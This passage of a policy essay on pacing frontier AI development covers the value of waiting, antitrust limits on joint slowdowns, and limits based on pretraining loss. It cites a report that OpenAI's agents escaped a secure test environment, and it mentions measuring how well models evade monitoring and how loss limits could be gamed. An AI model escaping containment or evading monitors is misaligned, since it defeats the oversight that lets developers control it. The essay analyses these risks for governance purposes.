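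The result depends heavily on counting only people alive now. A forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that this approach leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a ten-year delay gives up 0.001 percent of that future. Making a good outcome two percentage points more likely would be worth 2,000 times what the delay gives up. People who accept the same forecasts can therefore disagree about whether to wait.

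Another objection to delay is that the same argument would have justified delaying the industrial revolution, which also changed the world irreversibly. This is a good objection to a general rule of delaying large changes. But waiting has option value only if people learn something useful by waiting, and it is hard to see what people in 1750 would have learned about factories without building any.

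Amodei uses the same test to explain why he opposed a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act independently, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. This is a sensible reason for him to change his mind, but it also suggests that developers should keep using and testing current models while they wait to build better ones.

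### Can anyone exercise a pause?

A single company can pause training on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) links to a September report that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. But a company that pauses for long falls behind its rivals, which is why Amodei wants the companies to slow down together.

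An agreement among AI developers to slow down may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow progress and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of their case concerns 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

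Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks.

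It is reasonable to be suspicious when an AI developer calls for a slowdown, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for one. That is a reason to let someone else set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is unnecessary.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The audits could provide some of the information needed for a pause, but the terms, as Basu describes them,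 do little to plan for one.

Developers also need a way to tell when to stop. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

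Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

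Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond. They could change their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to misbehave. So a limit on loss alone could make AI more dangerous without slowing it much.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure, but still think a limit would be better than nothing. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The extra measures would make the limit harder to evade but give companies more to argue about. If three measures are below the limit and one is above it, a company with a valuable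 model to finish will say the fourth is wrong. German governments moved the deadline for hydrogen plants when much less was at stake.

The companies should therefore agree on how to settle such disputes before any of them reaches the limit, and let outsiders do the measuring. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the access they would need, but its rivals would have to do the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Such a law would bind every American developer and remove the need for a private agreement that might break antitrust law. But it is also the kind of early statute that Rinehart advises against. If developers can't wait unless the government acts, postponing the law preserves the government's option to wait but takes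 that option away from developers.

A temporary waiver for safety talks would be a smaller step. Congress could let it expire after a year, which would make mistakes easy to reverse, and require a government official to attend the talks, which would make collusion harder. The companies could then at least discuss a common limit, although they would not have to adopt one.
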